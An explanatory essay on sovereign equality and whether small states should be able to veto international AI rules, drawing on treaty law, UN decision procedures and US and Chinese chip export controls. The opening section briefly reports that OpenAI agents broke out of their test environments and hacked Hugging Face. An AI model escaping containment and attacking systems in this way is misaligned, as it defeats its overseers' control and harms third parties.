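# Sovereign Equality and the Case for Small-State Vetoes over International AI Rules

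## What is a small-state veto, and what would it protect against?

A small-state veto over international AI rules would let a single government, however small, stop a group of states from adopting a rule for any of them. Some lawyers, diplomats and scholars favour giving this power to small and developing countries. Their legal argument starts from sovereign equality, the principle in Article 2(1) of the UN Charter that every state has the same legal standing whatever its size or power. They also worry that without a veto, the United States, China and the companies based there will set the terms on which everyone else gets AI. Opponents worry more that one refusal could block a needed rule and leave every country exposed if AI can do serious harm across borders.

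The dispute took its present form in September 2026, when the UN Security Council met on the 23rd to discuss AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes this as the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including the chance that humans lose control of them. Two months earlier, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Some of the pressure to slow down came from the AI industry. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called on developers to "pace the frontier", which *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) defines as slowing development until safety work and independent oversight catch up. The heads of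 OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help work out the details.

Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Council that his government took these calls seriously, but that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, call this a middle position. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) gives his reasoning more fully. Dar argued that everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, so Pakistan has something to gain if somebody restrains the developers. But if a few governments and companies set the pace while restrictions hold everybody else back, existing divides widen and a safety agenda can become a strategy for shutting countries out. A government that accepts both points will want limits on frontier AI,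 along with a way to refuse limits that hold back only the latecomers.

Dar asked for open forums with universal participation under UN auspices, which is much less than a veto. Pakistan was speaking as an elected member of the Security Council, with a term that its Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives as 2025–2026. Elected members can vote but have no veto, while the five permanent members, including the United States and China, have both. The Council is also the only UN body whose resolutions can be legally binding, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*; resolutions of the General Assembly, where all 193 members sit, are recommendations. A small-state veto would therefore give more governments a power that some already have in AI diplomacy.

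### What the rules would cover, and whom

Frontier AI means the most advanced AI models available at a given time. Developers need compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them, to train and run these models. A safety measure is an international rule meant to reduce severe AI risks, such as required testing, limits on training or a pause. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes several ideas raised by speakers at the September meeting that could become safety measures. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what frontier models can do. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.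 He also proposed evaluation systems that would let states check frontier capabilities for themselves.

The AI powers are the states that have most frontier AI development and the chips used for it, chiefly the United States and China. These two countries took opposite positions at the meeting. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about controlling AI were no reason to constrain it with new global governance, while China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said every country should be able to choose its AI technology as it sees fit.

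Weaker states are small and developing states with little frontier AI capacity and little bargaining power. "Small" is used loosely, since Pakistan, with more than 240 million people and nuclear weapons, is still a weaker state in frontier AI. The group overlaps with the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific, which often negotiate as the Group of 77. The match is inexact because China, which usually sides with the Group of 77, is an AI power, and Iceland, a rich country, has little say over frontier AI.

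### Voice, the right to stay out and the veto

People who want "a say" for weaker states can mean quite different powers, which a hypothetical case helps to distinguish. Forty states meet to draft a treaty that caps the compute a developer may use to train a single model. Thirty-nine like the draft. The fortieth, a small country building its first large data centre, hopes to rent it to AI developers and objects that the cap would end the project.

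If the fortieth state has only a voice, its delegates can speak, circulate amendments and explain their objection. The other thirty-nine have to listen, but they don't have to change the text. They can adopt the cap anyway, and if the body can bind all its members, the cap binds the objector too. Jahangir and Hendrix quote a speech from the same week as the Council meeting, in which Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, called for AI rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Taken literally, this is a demand for voice, because a state can have every opportunity to shape a rule and still be outvoted.

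The right to stay out is a state's freedom to remain outside an agreement, with no duties under it, while others go ahead. Here the thirty-nine states adopt and ratify the cap, the fortieth does not, and its data centre opens without a limit. This is the normal position in treaty law. Under the general rule in Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without its consent. The thirty-nine bear some of the burden of this freedom, because a developer who dislikes the cap can now go to the fortieth state.

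A veto is a single state's power to block a decision for the whole group. If the fortieth state vetoes the cap, the cap won't apply to its own data centre or to any data centre in the other thirty-nine countries, including those of the largest developers.

The right to stay out already protects the objector from new legal duties, so the veto adds nothing there. It does add the power to stop the other thirty-nine states from agreeing to rules among themselves. Defenders of the veto have to explain why a small country needs that power, and they usually say that an agreement among other states can hurt a country without binding it.

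### Majority, unanimity and consensus

The decision rule determines whether the fortieth state has a veto. The choice of rule may soon matter in practice. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that in November 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year.

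Under majority voting, a lone objector has no veto, and the cap passes by 39 votes to 1. Some bodies require two thirds instead of a half, but a lone objector still loses. Under unanimity, a single no vote defeats the cap. In the strictest version, an abstention or an absence does too.

Consensus means adoption without a vote when no state formally objects. According to InforMEA, an information portal on environmental treaties, the chair asks whether there is consensus and, if nobody formally objects, declares that "it is so decided". Silence counts as acceptance, which makes consensus easier to reach than strict unanimity. The fortieth state could dislike the cap but let it through and explain its reservations afterwards. To block the cap, it would have to object openly, and a country that relies on the other thirty-nine for trade or aid may hesitate to do so.

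A single state's objection is a veto when a conference's rules allow decisions only by consensus. It has less force where the meeting can vote instead. The General Assembly adopts roughly 80% of its resolutions by consensus, according to the United Nations, but a member that objects there only forces a vote, which it may lose.

The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, was put to consensus and then to a vote in 2013. The negotiating conference's rules required consensus, so it failed to adopt the text when Syria, Iran and North Korea objected. A few days later the General Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, as *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* recounts. The three governments had a veto at the conference but not in the Assembly. In either case they could still stay out of the treaty,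 because adopting a treaty's text does not make any state a party to it.

That last point applies to treaties in general, because adopting a text and accepting its obligations are separate steps. By default, every state that takes part in drawing up a treaty must consent to the text. At an international conference, however, two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it, unless the same majority decides on a different rule. If forty states vote, 27 are enough. The fortieth state could lose the vote on the wording and still decline to ratify, but it would have a veto there only if at least 26 other governments had first agreed to a rule that gave it one.

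A consensus rule would also give every participating state the same power to block, not just the weak ones. Russia, which already has a veto in the Security Council, told the September meeting that dialogue on AI must rest on consensus and that states should settle controls at the national level, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language news report by 尚 and 谭 (2026). The United States, which has openly opposed new global governance for AI, would gain the same power. A veto for weaker states alone would need a rule defining which states count as weak, and the AI powers would presumably have to agree to that rule.

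### Two kinds of imposition

Imposition means making a state live under terms it did not accept. A binding rule can do this, as when thirty-nine states pass the cap in a body whose decisions bind all forty.

Control of the chip supply can also pressure a state into joining a treaty. Suppose the fortieth state stays outside the treaty, but the thirty-nine include every country that makes advanced AI chips, and they agree to sell chips only to states that accept the cap. The fortieth state is legally free to host training runs of any size but has no chips to run them on. Its government may well sign in the end, and its signature would formally count as consent.

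A vote can directly stop only the binding rule. With a veto, the fortieth state could have kept both the sales clause and the cap out of the treaty. The veto would not have stopped a chip-making country from doing the same thing alone through an export control, which is a government's restriction on sending goods or technology abroad. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and no foreign government gets a vote on it. Dar's warning seems to cover both kinds of imposition, since he spoke of restrictions that hold others back and objected to leaving decisions with a handful of companies as well as capitals.

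A veto also works only in a forum where the state has a seat. The Center on International Cooperation saw AI governance proceeding separately in three places that September: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, and the universal processes of the UN. A consensus rule at the UN would give Pakistan or Barbados no power over a deal between the United States and China. A veto is useful against imposition through supply mainly as something to trade. For example, the fortieth state can offer to let the cap through if the chip-making countries promise to keep selling chips.

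### Holdouts and spoilers

A state that makes such an offer is a holdout, which refuses in order to get better terms, whereas a spoiler refuses in order to defeat the measure. The fortieth state is a holdout if it would accept the cap in exchange for something like guaranteed access to compute elsewhere. That demand is realistic, since participants at the November 2026 summit in Barbados where Guterres made his appeal proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua. The state is a spoiler if its whole business plan is to host developers who want to escape the cap, and it would value the treaty's failure more than anything the others could offer.

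The other thirty-nine states can find it very hard to tell a spoiler, which wants to stop the agreement, from a holdout, which wants better terms. A spoiler has good reason to keep making demands, because haggling looks more respectable than sabotage and uses up time. A holdout does better if the others believe it will never give way. The thirty-nine can test which it is only by making offers, and each round of offers delays the cap. Even a holdout is not necessarily in the right. It might be seeking relief from a term that really is unfair, or it might be demanding as much as it thinks the others will concede. A state can use a veto equally well for any of these purposes.

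### The case on each side

Supporters of the veto argue that the right to stay out does little for a country that cannot get chips or models on its own, so the others should need its consent before they adopt a rule. If every participant could block a rule, the AI powers would have to offer terms that even the weakest participant could accept.

Opponents argue that a safety measure protects people in every country, including those with no AI industry, and that no single government should be able to take that protection away from the rest. The more states hold a veto, the more likely it is that one of them will obstruct agreement. Weaker states can want the protection as much as stronger ones. At the September meeting, Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, said the Council could not wait for a total collapse before building collective defences, according to The News International's *UN security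 council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

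## Does sovereign equality give a state the right to block a rule?

A government can ask for a veto over AI rules because a veto would be useful, or claim one as a right it already has. The claim of right rests on sovereign equality, a principle nearly every government endorses. For a long time, many lawyers and diplomats took it to mean that other states could never outvote a sovereign one.

### From Vattel to the UN Charter

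The best-known statement of sovereign equality is in *The Law of Nations* (1758), by the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel. He reasoned by analogy with human beings, whom he considered naturally free and equal. Nations consist of human beings and have no common ruler, so he concluded that they must be free and equal too, however much they differ in strength. "A dwarf is as much a man as a giant," he wrote, and a small republic is as sovereign as the most powerful kingdom.

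Vattel concluded that each nation judges for itself what its duties require, and that a treaty binds only the nations that made it. Neither a powerful kingdom nor a small republic can therefore dictate to the other. If two kingdoms make a treaty that violates none of the republic's rights, they are using their own liberty, and on his reasoning the republic has to tolerate it.

By the early twentieth century, according to *Unanimous Consent in International Organization* (1928), many people believed that unanimity was an "inevitable corollary" of sovereignty. They reasoned that if nobody may limit a sovereign state against its will, nobody may outvote it. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, told a conference on Central America in 1922 that unanimity followed from the status of states in international law. States would have a general legal right to block AI rules only if this belief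 were true.

Requiring unanimity did not always help states seeking equality. In 1919 Japan wanted the founders of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, to endorse the equality of nations and the just treatment of their nationals. Koskenniemi and Kari (2020) recount in *Sovereign Equality* that the proposal gradually won broad support but failed because the support was not unanimous.

The phrase "sovereign equality" entered diplomacy in October 1943, when the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China called for a new organisation based on "the sovereign equality of all peace-loving States" in the Moscow Declaration on General Security. Article 2(1) of the United Nations Charter adopts the same principle for all its members. All four governments later took permanent seats on the Security Council, each with a veto that most members lack. They are very unlikely to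 have thought that sovereign equality required every state to have the same power to block decisions.

### Kelsen's argument

In *The Principle of Sovereign Equality of States as a Basis for International Organization* (1944), Hans Kelsen, an Austrian legal theorist living in the United States, examined whether a right not to be outvoted follows from the Moscow wording.

Sovereignty originally meant supreme authority, but a state with absolutely supreme authority could have no legal duties to anyone, and there would be no international law for states to be equal under. Kelsen therefore defined a sovereign state more narrowly, as one subject only to international law and not to the law of any other state. By this test, Kenya is sovereign because neither the United States nor China can pass laws for it. It can be sovereign without having agreed to every international rule that applies to it.

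Kelsen also narrowed the idea of equality. He argued that all states have the same capacity to acquire rights and duties, even though the rights and duties they actually have differ. A coastal state has rights at sea that a landlocked one lacks, and every treaty gives its parties duties that outsiders don't have. Equal capacity means that states in the same circumstances get the same treatment, which rules out very little, as he recognised. For example, a rule that gave special privileges to every state making advanced AI chips would meet this standard because it would treat all the chip-making states alike.

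Many lawyers also claimed that nothing can bind a state without or against its will, and they derived the unanimity rule from that. Kelsen objected that neither definition contains this claim. If a state is sovereign as long as only international law binds it, that law could still be made by majority vote. Equal capacity for rights and duties also leaves room for majority voting, and when each state has one vote, outvoted states have as much say as the others.

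Finally, Kelsen argued that states can make a treaty that creates a body and lets a majority of its members bind the rest. No rule of international law makes such a treaty void. When a member later loses a vote, the decision binds it against its present will, but it remains sovereign because the decision's force comes from a treaty, not from another state's law. Governments had already made such arrangements. According to *Unanimous Consent in International Organization*, amendments to the labour section of the 1919 peace treaty with Germany took effect once the states on the League's Council and three quarters of the members had ratified them, so the remaining quarter had no veto.

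Kelsen wanted an international court with compulsory jurisdiction at the centre of the new organisation, and he thought sovereign equality allowed it. Koskenniemi and Kari quote his warning that if governments found even such a court incompatible with sovereign equality, the coming peace would be only a short armistice.

If Kelsen was right, the fortieth state in the earlier example could join a body that adopts compute caps by majority, lose the vote and remain as sovereign as before. It would need a ground other than sovereign equality for calling the decision unlawful.

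### Consent as positive law

A defender of state consent can accept all of this, because a rule can be law without following from a concept. Under positive law, the law that states have actually made, a treaty does not bind states outside it. The Permanent Court of International Justice put the idea very broadly in the *Lotus* case of 1927, holding that the rules binding states come from their own free will. *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a commentary on the version of the rule that also covers international organisations, treats it as a fundamental principle, with some exceptions in practice.

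The reply works, but it supports something weaker than a veto. As positive law, the consent rule extends only as far as states have accepted it, and they insist on it less strictly than they once did. The rule protects a state from a treaty it never joined, but a member of a majority-voting body can still lose a vote, since it consented to that procedure when it joined. This consent can fairly be called thin, because the state agreed in advance to decisions whose content nobody yet knew. The decision still binds the state, though the thinness of its consent is a reason to read the voting rules before signing and perhaps a moral reason to improve them.

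Sovereign equality alone does not give a state the right to block a rule. States are equal in this respect whether all of them have a veto or none does, so equality is an argument only against giving vetoes to some states and not others. Giving every state a veto requires a separate argument that each state's consent matters more than the group's ability to decide.

### What the new states wanted in 1970

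By the 1960s, most UN members had played no part in drafting the Charter. Many were former colonies, and equal legal standing had given them little control over foreign-owned mines and oil fields. Koskenniemi and Kari describe how these states, with support from the Soviet bloc, tried to turn sovereign equality into a demand for economic change. Above all, they wanted it to include a state's right to dispose freely of its natural wealth, which would have let governments nationalise foreign property under their own laws. Western governments preferred to restate "juridical equality", meaning equal standing before the law.

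The restatement came in the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations and Co-operation* (1970), usually called the Friendly Relations Declaration. Under it, all states have equal rights and duties whatever their economic, social or political differences. The declaration lists six elements of sovereign equality:

- States are juridically equal.
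- Each state enjoys the rights inherent in full sovereignty.
- Each must respect the personality of other states.
- A state's territorial integrity and political independence are inviolable.
- Each may freely choose its political, social, economic and cultural systems.
- Each must comply in good faith with its international obligations and live in peace with others.

The list includes neither a right to block other states' decisions nor an equal part in making them. Its only significant addition to a 1945 draft was the freedom to choose a system.

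The drafting committee agreed in principle to mention natural wealth, but it never found wording that both sides would accept. The developing countries' text would have endorsed nationalisation on domestic terms, while Western governments wanted owners to keep a claim to compensation under international law. Because the committee included only what had consensus, it also left out a right to equal participation in international institutions and multilateral treaties, and a ban on experiments that harm other countries. Both would be useful today to a small state worried about frontier AI. The consensus rule let a minority of richer states keep the majority's proposals out of the text that defines sovereign equality.

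Koskenniemi and Kari also give a deeper reason for the failure, which is that favouring poorer states requires agreement on which differences matter and why. Anyone can apply formal equality without making such a judgement, because every state gets the treatment due to a state. Citizens of one country often share enough solidarity to accept higher taxes on the rich, but governments share no comparable standard. An official ranking of states would also recall the "standard of civilization" that European lawyers once used to deny other peoples equal status. A veto reserved for weaker states would face the same difficulty.

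The clearest statement of a state's right to stay out of a treaty came five years later, in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a political agreement between the Cold War blocs in Europe and North America. The participating states listed what sovereign equality involves, including the right "to be or not to be a party to bilateral or multilateral treaties". This right covers only a state's own participation.

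### A treaty between the United States and China

Suppose the United States and China sign an AI treaty without inviting Kenya. One clause requires developers to submit any model trained with more than a set amount of compute for outside testing. Another requires all states to report large training runs on their territory, and a third lets any government see the test results if it keeps them confidential.

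Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the reporting clause creates no duty for Kenya, even though it refers to all states. A duty would arise only if the two powers meant to create one and Kenya expressly accepted it in writing, as Article 35 requires. Rights are easier to acquire, because Article 36 presumes that Kenya agrees to a right the two powers offer it unless Kenya indicates otherwise. If Kenya asks for the test results, it has to observe the confidentiality condition.

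Article 37 also gives Kenya some power over later changes, but only changes to its own duties and rights under the treaty. Once Kenya has accepted the reporting duty, the United States and China need its consent to alter that duty, unless all three had agreed otherwise. Kenya can also stop the two powers from withdrawing its access to the test results if they originally meant that access to be irrevocable without its consent.

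Kenya could also acquire a duty through custom, meaning a general practice that states follow because they accept it as law. Article 38 does not rule this out, but custom is hard to establish. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, Denmark and the Netherlands argued before the International Court of Justice that a treaty rule on dividing the seabed bound West Germany, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it. The Court found too little practice to turn the rule into custom, so West Germany was not bound. Two states testing their own models would not create a custom either, but testing might eventually become one if most countries with large data centres did the same and treated it as a legal duty.

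Vattel thought that custom rests on tacit consent and that a nation could declare it would no longer follow one. Under modern law, a state such as Kenya generally has to object while a customary rule is still forming, and keep objecting afterwards, to be exempt from it. The objection exempts only that state, and the rule can still bind all the others.

None of this allows Kenya to stop the treaty. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* lets the United States and China decide how and when their agreement enters into force. Kenya would be in a stronger position if it had taken part in the negotiations, because under Article 24 a treaty by default enters into force only once every negotiating state has consented to be bound. In a three-way negotiation, that comes close to a veto. But the two powers could write a different clause, or leave the negotiations and sign a treaty without Kenya.

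If they then refused to sell chips to any country that would not report its training runs, Kenya could cite the Friendly Relations Declaration, in which the UN General Assembly declared that no state may use economic measures to coerce another into subordinating its sovereign rights. *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) weakens that argument. In that case, the International Court of Justice declined to find that American aid cuts and a trade embargo broke the customary ban on intervention. It did find that the embargo violated a treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries, so Kenya's lawyers would probably do better to look for a trade commitment than to rely on sovereign equality.

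### Unequal votes among equal members

The Charter itself gives some states much more power than others. Under Article 27, non-procedural Security Council decisions need nine of fifteen votes, including the concurring votes of the permanent members, so each permanent member has a veto. Under Article 25, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, so Kenya may have to obey a resolution it had no vote on.

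In 1945, smaller states objected to the special status that the plan for the United Nations gave the great powers. Koskenniemi and Kari quote the Dutch government's complaint that the plan asked smaller states to "perpetuate and legalise an existing de-facto position of inferiority". Turkey wanted the General Assembly to make the final decisions on peace and security. The smaller states gave way because the leading powers would not join without special status. The great powers' privileges also had defenders, such as the Soviet jurist Eugene Korovin, who argued that the privileges served all states because they came with special duties.

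Viola, Snidal and Zürn (2015), in *Sovereign (In)equality in the Evolution of the International System*, distinguish equality before the law from political equality, which concerns representation and votes. The law can apply to states consistently while an institution gives some of them more power. In the International Monetary Fund, for example, every member has a vote, but the weight of that vote depends on the member's economic strength.

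Small states don't have a veto over Charter amendments either. Under Article 108, an amendment binds every member once two thirds of them have adopted it and two thirds, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, have ratified it. With 193 members, that means 129 ratifications, so the other 64 states could all vote no and still be bound. The drafters plainly saw no contradiction between sovereign equality and majority rule, since they put both into the same treaty.

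Article 2(6) directs the UN to ensure that non-members act on the Charter's principles as far as peace and security require. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that a treaty cannot bind outsiders, and lawyers have disagreed over whether it places a duty on non-members or only instructs the UN. The provision matters less now that almost every state has joined, but the founders were clearly willing to limit the right to stay out where security was at stake.

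### When the Security Council made general rules

Security Council decisions usually concern a particular country or conflict. But Resolution 1373, adopted seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, required every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets, with no end date. Many of these duties came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified at the time. Governments that had never accepted the treaty had to follow much of its content, and few of them objected in the weeks after the attacks.

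Security Council Resolution 1540 in 2004 met much more resistance. It barred all states from helping non-state actors acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and required states to adopt domestic laws and controls. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) contrasts this method with the usual slowness of treaty-making. The method appealed because it was fast, but the five permanent members had first worked on the draft among themselves. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* records that more than a third of all UN members spoke at the open debate that followed. According to the Security Council's record, one delegate said, "Those who are bound should be heard."

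Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, objected most directly. Its ambassador, Munir Akram, said the Council "cannot legislate for the world". RFE/RL also reported his arguments that the threat was not imminent and that existing treaties already dealt with it. He thought five nuclear-armed states with vetoes were the wrong group to oversee non-proliferation. But Pakistan voted for the resolution, which passed unanimously. By Akram's account in the UN Security Council's record, the sponsors revised the draft three times to meet the concerns of Pakistan and others, which enabled his government to support it. Pakistan won changes without a veto, but it had a seat and a vote on the Council, unlike most of the 191 states the resolution would bind.

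In paragraph 5 of the final text, the UN Security Council also specified that the resolution would not alter the rights and duties of parties to the main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. This limit made it easier to present the resolution as filling a gap in the law. The wider objection remained, and the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI still asked in its 2007 yearbook whether the Council was exceeding its authority.

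### Could the Council do the same for AI?

The United Nations Security Council could probably impose an AI rule on a state that objects to it. The Council would first have to determine, under Article 39 of the UN Charter, that some use or development of AI threatens international peace. It could then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as requiring every state to make developers test models above a certain size. A state such as Kenya could not opt out, and under Article 103 its duty to comply would prevail over conflicting treaty obligations. The Charter's usual protection for domestic affairs does not prevent such enforcement measures.

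Critics can argue that the drafters designed these powers for particular crises, since Article 41 mentions cutting economic relations and communications, and a permanent duty to regulate software looks rather different. But the article says the measures "may include" those examples, so the list isn't closed, and the two earlier resolutions are precedents for general rules. The case for filling a gap might be stronger for AI, because frontier AI has no set of treaties comparable to the weapons treaties Akram could point to in 2004. His point about imminence would be harder to answer, because governments that accept a general risk from AI may still deny that it is urgent enough to bypass a treaty negotiation.

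Getting the votes is the larger obstacle. Either the United States or Russia might well veto the resolution, given the positions they took in September. Seven elected members could also defeat it together by withholding their votes, since only eight would remain.

If the permanent members did agree, weaker states would have reason to look closely at the terms. Resolution 1540 focused on non-state actors and did not restrict the nuclear powers' own arsenals. A similar AI resolution could require every government to police private developers while exempting the large powers' military systems. The Security Council could lawfully impose it on all member states, and only the five permanent members would have had the power to veto it.

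### Where a veto comes from

Sovereign equality therefore gives Kenya a strong right to stay out of a treaty between the AI powers, though customary law or the Security Council could still bind it. It gives Kenya a veto only in a body whose rules provide one, such as a conference that has agreed to decide by consensus. States get such rules by bargaining. In 1945 the five permanent members had unusual leverage because Article 110 required all of them to ratify the Charter before it could enter into force, but only a majority of the other signatories. A small state can refuse to join an AI body that offers it no veto, but refusing will win concessions only if the other states need it as a member.

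## How can AI powers set terms for states that never agreed?

A state can stay out of every AI treaty and still need chips, models and customers from countries that attach conditions to them. Malaysia is in that position. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that he would accept an American condition that US companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. He didn't expect this to be a problem, "because we have no other choice" if the country wants to advance its semiconductor industry. But he would not accept terms that kept Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets.

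Malaysia consented in law. Its government negotiated with President Trump and his officials, accepted one term and ruled out another. It could rule out the second because it decides which foreign companies may build factories on its territory. It has much less power over the advanced AI chips its data centres import, because the United States claims control over those chips even when foreign factories make them.

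### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The claim rests on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods that companies make abroad with American technology. Suppose a Malaysian data-centre company orders AI chips from a designer outside the United States, and a factory in Taiwan makes them. Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026), an essay by the Indian law student Shivam Kumar, explains how Washington can stop such a sale even if no American company is directly involved:

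1. The designer's engineers lay out the chip with specialised software, most of which is American.
2. The factory in Taiwan makes the chip on machines that depend on American components. Even ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, uses significant American parts.
3. Because American technology helped produce the chip, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control office of the US Commerce Department, applies US export rules to it. If those rules require a licence for Malaysia, the seller has to get one.
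4. If the seller ships the chips without a licence, BIS can put it on the Entity List. No American person or company may then do business with it.

Most large technology companies rely on American software, cloud services, customers and banks, so a listing could ruin them. Kumar argues that foreign companies comply more because of this risk than because of any legal duty. BIS therefore doesn't need to give the Malaysian government an order, as long as the seller fears losing the American market more than it wants a Malaysian customer.

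### Malaysia under the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS used this reach in the AI Diffusion Rule, which put every country in one of three tiers. The top tier held the United States and eighteen close allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. The bottom tier held 23 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Every other country, including most of the Global South, was in the middle tier.

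Malaysia was a middle-tier country. In the top tier, its companies could have imported advanced chips without a licence, while in the bottom tier, BIS would have presumptively denied any licence application. By Kumar's account, all Malaysian buyers together could have received the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s, Nvidia chips that regulators use as a unit of computing capacity, from 2025 through 2027 before licence requirements applied.

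The price of the chips gives some idea of how tight the cap was. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of sixteen H100s at about $500,000, so the 50,000 allowed under the cap would have cost roughly $1.6 billion. Google alone has a $15 billion project in Malaysia, though that sum covers more than chips, and the rule had separate allowances for approved companies. The national cap would have left room for universities and local businesses, but much less for building a regional data-centre hub.

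Malaysia could have doubled its chip cap by signing an agreement with the United States and aligning its export controls with American security standards. This would have let American officials shape part of Malaysian trade policy. Malaysia would have been free to refuse, but it would then have gone without access to another 50,000 chips.

None of this took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from US partners and allies and from companies that wanted to sell more chips. BIS formally removed most of the rule only in November 2026, though the 2025 announcement is often called the rescission. The governments that complained had no veto, and Washington still dropped the caps. It's hard to say how much their complaints mattered, since a new administration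 had also taken office.

### The American rules in late 2026

The next large change favoured China. On 15 January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it should refuse exports of certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China and began to review applications case by case. Applicants had to stay within volume limits tied to domestic sales, send the chips for independent testing and vet their customers. Chips made abroad also faced a 25% tariff before re-export. Six days later, a House of Representatives committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to ban exports of a newer generation of chips to China for two years. Kumar points out that companies in middle-tier countries have to plan around these swings, although their governments have no formal say in them.

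US controls on AI chips began to affect Malaysia directly in November. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the Trump administration issued a new rule on the 16th, as the president set off to meet Xi Jinping. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule took effect three days later and has two main parts that affect Malaysian data centres.

One part requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will divert them. Qualifying buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. If a local company and Google had identical data centres in Malaysia, the local company's supplier would need a licence, while Google's would only need to file a report.

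The other part deals with remote access, because a Chinese company doesn't have to import chips if it can rent them over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia. Suppliers anywhere in the world now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each.

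This control still applies after the chips are delivered. If a Malaysian company buys them for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese developer above the threshold, that change of use can require a licence. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. American law therefore affects whom a Malaysian company may serve from Malaysia with chips it already owns.

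BIS (2026) justified the rule on security grounds, as a way to stop remote computing in third countries from circumventing existing restrictions. Foreign governments and companies can submit comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. Singapore's government responded cautiously. Its ministries said they were studying the details and talking to US authorities, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, quotes a government spokesperson as saying that Singapore did not condone companies using their ties to the country to break other countries' laws.

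### China's draft controls

A country that dislikes these terms can turn to China, whose companies make many of the best openly available models. But Beijing is drafting its own export controls. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a proposal of 16 October that covers 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas. The draft does not cover foreign customers who use a model through a website, app or programming interface, and it exempts technology that developers have already made public.

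These exceptions leave much of the trade open, and China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. A Malaysian company could keep using a Chinese chatbot or running a model that its developer had already released. It would have trouble getting a restricted new model to run on its own servers, where the supplier could not later switch it off. The draft would thus make the newest Chinese models easiest to get in the form that leaves foreign customers most dependent on the supplier.

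The list is still a draft, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters already have to register transactions involving the listed technologies in advance. At the Security Council, China's ambassador defended countries' freedom to choose their AI technology, but the draft would let Beijing decide whether other countries could make some of those choices.

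### Pax Silica

The United States also sets terms through groups of willing governments. In December 2025, it launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure AI supply chains, with the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. A separate AI Opportunity Statement, which promotes access to AI and its wider use, lists 35 countries. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), which appears to cover the same statement, describes a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI.

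Every member of Pax Silica chose to sign, but the group could still put pressure on outsiders. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recounts that when India considered what it could expect from joining, some commentators described the group as a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. A country with no chip industry might sign mainly to avoid being cut off. If enough countries do that, the group's preference for light regulation will start to look like a global consensus, even though some members wanted chips more than the policy.

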